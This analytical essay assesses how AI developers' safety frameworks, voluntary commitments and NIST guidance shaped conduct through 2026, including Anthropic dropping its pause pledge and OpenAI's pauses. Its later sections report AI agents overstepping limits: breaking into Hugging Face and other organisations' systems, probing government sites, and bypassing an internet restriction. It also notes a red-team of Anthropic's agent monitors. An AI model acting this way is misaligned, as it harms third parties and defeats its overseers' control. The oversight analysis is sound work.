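Anthropic's framework, for example, contains every element on METR's list but earns about a third of SaferAI's possible points. Both results can be right, because a framework that mentions outside oversight in one vague sentence contains that element but earns few points for it. The two assessments also have different dates, and all five companies revised their frameworks during this period.

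The graders agree much more on how the companies rank. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for this subject. Axios points out that the institute's panel also includes several people who are very worried about advanced AI. A less worried panel might have given every company higher grades.

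None of the three systems measures whether a company follows its framework, though the institute's index records that Anthropic and Meta had put most of their policies into practice by June 2026 and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. But Anthropic's entry comes from its own survey response, and the institute says it cannot independently verify such claims.

### Tests that developers leave out

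The index's reviewers also found that none of the nine companies had run an uplift trial with human participants on the flagship model that the index covered. Tarn paid for this kind of study, and NIST gave advice in January 2025 on how to run one. Developers know about the method. OpenAI ran a study with 100 participants in January 2024, and Anthropic used uplift trials to evaluate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model.

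The reviewers also found almost no independent review of the companies' own safety tests. Outside testers do examine models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of them, and other companies disclose little about what their testers may publish. OpenAI admitted that its staff had been using its model widely for a while before outsiders finished testing it. Soon afterward, OpenAI's own agents did damage during this kind of internal use.

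There are exceptions. In early 2026 METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic let an outsider look for faults that it could have kept to itself. That is better evidence of good practice than a statement in a framework, although Anthropic chose both the outsider and the systems.

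### Late safety reports

Model releases are a good test of whether companies keep their safety promises, because delaying a release costs money. In 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on their significant new models, including the results of safety tests. In spring and summer 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without such a report. xAI did the same, but it had signed only the Seoul commitments, which contain a looser promise of openness.

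Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model. It published a model card, a short report on tests and limitations, about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental, but the public could already use it. In an open letter that August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card six weeks later.

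OpenAI had a reasonable excuse, because the 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. Google was simply late, and the Seoul commitments set no deadline for xAI to publish a report. In all three cases the company decided whether and when to publish, and no one had the authority to overrule it.

Some of the complaints probably arose because critics could quote the shared promises. Publicity may then have led the developers to release the missing reports within weeks rather than months. European law may also have influenced xAI, because the law's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The voluntary promises had not been enough to prevent the delays, but under California's SB 53, a delay like Google's could now bring a fine.

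### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when no other large developer had one. The company promised to pause, whatever its competitors did, if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards for that level were ready.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped that pledge. It now says only that it would consider a pause, under conditions that depend on its competitors. It also turned some of its old promises into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

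The case for the change is that one company's pause does little good if less careful rivals continue and take the lead. A promise that a company no longer intends to keep is also worse than an honest revision, because outsiders may rely on it. But the old pledge was valuable because it did not depend on rivals. If Tarn will pause only when its competitors do, and they have the same condition, each can wait for another to pause first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries stop at the same time on terms that others can verify.

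The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled their pledges to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that companies sometimes weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why, and warned that outsiders then cannot tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat.

All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but this did not prevent these changes. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can technically comply while rewriting its framework. SB 53 did not prevent the changes either, since it lets developers weaken their frameworks.

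Competition is the simpler explanation for the change, because OpenAI had added a clause about competitors' behaviour to its framework in April 2025, before California passed SB 53. The law had been in force for less than two months when the change was made, but it may also have encouraged it, since it made firm promises riskier.

Publicity failed too, because a framework can improve on most criteria while losing the one promise that would have required the company to give something up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework a C that summer. A year later the framework got a B-, even though one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel had changed slightly, so the comparison is loose, but the new policy was also more detailed, with a named officer in charge and outside reviews of the company's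 risk reports.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, OpenAI did pause some of its training. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their skill at cyberattacks. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

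On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

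OpenAI's own framework partly explains the tighter controls. The version that METR quotes requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" capabilities even during development. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, so the framework required tighter controls.

The framework fits the shelved release less well. It tracked three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that exceeds its instructions does not obviously fall into any of these categories unless it does so by hacking, so OpenAI may have gone further than its written policy required.

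The shared standards add little. OpenAI had promised in Seoul to stop if risks became intolerable, but it had to define "intolerable" itself, in the same framework. NIST's incident practices and the White House accord came after these decisions.

The penalties in SB 53 are also too small to matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. Ordinary law was a bigger threat, because a company whose agents break into another company's computers may face lawsuits and investigations whether or not it has a safety framework. OpenAI also faced intense publicity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and members of Congress introduced two bills within days of OpenAI's admission.

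OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop. Few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its limits, and an agent that escapes can damage OpenAI's own systems. In this respect the incidents resemble the accidents that chemical companies reduced, rather than the pollution they kept releasing. Self-interest and publicity together seem to best explain the pauses, though the framework seems to have partly determined their form. This is an inference from timing and motive, since outsiders know OpenAI's reasons only from its statements and the press.

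Anthropic's conduct that summer supports it. On 31 August, six months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused after something had gone wrong in public, although one had weakened its promise to do so and Anthropic had abandoned its own.

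This is encouraging, but the sacrifice was moderate. The August pause lasted weeks, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Shelving GPT-6.1 was probably a bigger sacrifice, though OpenAI still had Astra to sell. The pledges that the companies weakened were meant for a harder case, in which a model is dangerous, no accident has happened yet and a competitor is about to overtake the model's developer.

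### Traces of NIST's guidance

NIST's influence is easiest to find in the White House commitments, in which the companies promised to join a forum where they could adopt shared standards "such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". The researchers in the 2025 study gave all 16 companies a point for this because all had joined NIST's consortium. They gave another point to companies in a forum that demonstrably passes on information about risks. Only seven earned it, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum. Membership in the consortium was not enough, because there was no clear sign that it passed on such information.

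Some developers cite NIST. Microsoft organised its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024 around the headings of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. But Microsoft had published its own internal standard for responsible AI in 2022, before NIST finished the framework, so it may have adopted only NIST's vocabulary. In July 2023 Anthropic recommended that AI companies protect their models by building on NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which is older than Biden's order. Google DeepMind instead bases its security levels on work by RAND, a research organisation.

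AI 800-1, NIST's draft on misuse risk, came too late to be the source of most of the practices it describes. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks that covered capability thresholds, protection for model weights, release safeguards and conditions for stopping. NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1 that July. Its staff could draw on this earlier work, and parts of the draft read like an orderly account of what the leading companies said they were doing.

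A better test is whether companies changed their practices where the draft asked for more than they were already doing. At the end of 2024, most of the 16 companies still published little about how they protected model weights or rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, but the first draft was only five months old, too recent to blame NIST for that. The absence of uplift trials for the flagship models of 2026 is stronger evidence that the draft had little effect, because by then the advice had been public for well over a year.

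None of these studies isolates an effect of NIST's guidance. To do so, researchers would need a practice that developers did not use before July 2024 and that only some adopted afterwards, and evidence that those developers took it from NIST. This is difficult because the drafts allow developers to replace any practice with their own, and NIST keeps no list of those who follow its advice.

The case that NIST has changed developers' conduct is stronger for its model testing than for its written guidance, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the testing had an effect. NIST staff found faults in a particular model, which is help a developer could not have got from a general document.

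METR and the Future of Life Institute compare companies' frameworks with outside requirements drawn from the EU's Code of Practice and state laws such as SB 53. The institute also links the latest, fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. If that is right, some of the apparently voluntary progress since 2025 was preparation for the law.

### Whether standards record good practice or spread it

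One view is that these standards record what the leading developers already do. The early frameworks support this view, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before anyone asked for them, and the Seoul commitments then called for similar frameworks from other companies. The early signatories' higher scores on the White House promises also fit this view.

The other view is that standards improve everyone else's practices. Both views can be true, because a standard that only records what three companies already do can still introduce new practices to a fourth. The best evidence for this view is the rush of frameworks in February 2025. Meta is the best single example. It had no framework before Seoul, published one a week before the deadline, and by 2026 had the fourth-best grade of the nine companies in the index.

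Too few companies declined to sign the Seoul commitments to show whether signing leads companies to publish a framework. Of the nine companies in the index, seven signed, and five of those have published one. The two that did not sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not. Both are Chinese, however, and Z.ai, the only Chinese signatory among the nine, has not published a framework either. The institute's reviewers think that Chinese developers largely leave such questions to their government, which would explain all three cases even if signing had no effect.

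Even where the standards worked, they got companies to publish documents more reliably than to change their conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reported that reviewers saw a persistent gap between what companies published and what they did. Writing a framework takes a few people a few months, while running an uplift trial before each release, or giving an auditor the power to object, costs much more and can delay a product.

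Shared practice can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their own risk against that of competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards for everyone. Suppose Tarn and two rivals each promise to hold back any model that raises novices' success by more than 10 percentage points, but each may match the loosest limit in the industry. If one rival raises its limit to 15 points, Tarn and the other rival can do the same without breaking their promises, and nobody has to justify the new limit as safe.

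OpenAI's framework already allows adjustments of this kind, and the other leading developers have moved in the same direction. The signatories of the White House accord have promised minimum standards for January 2027, which will hold only if they contain no such exception.
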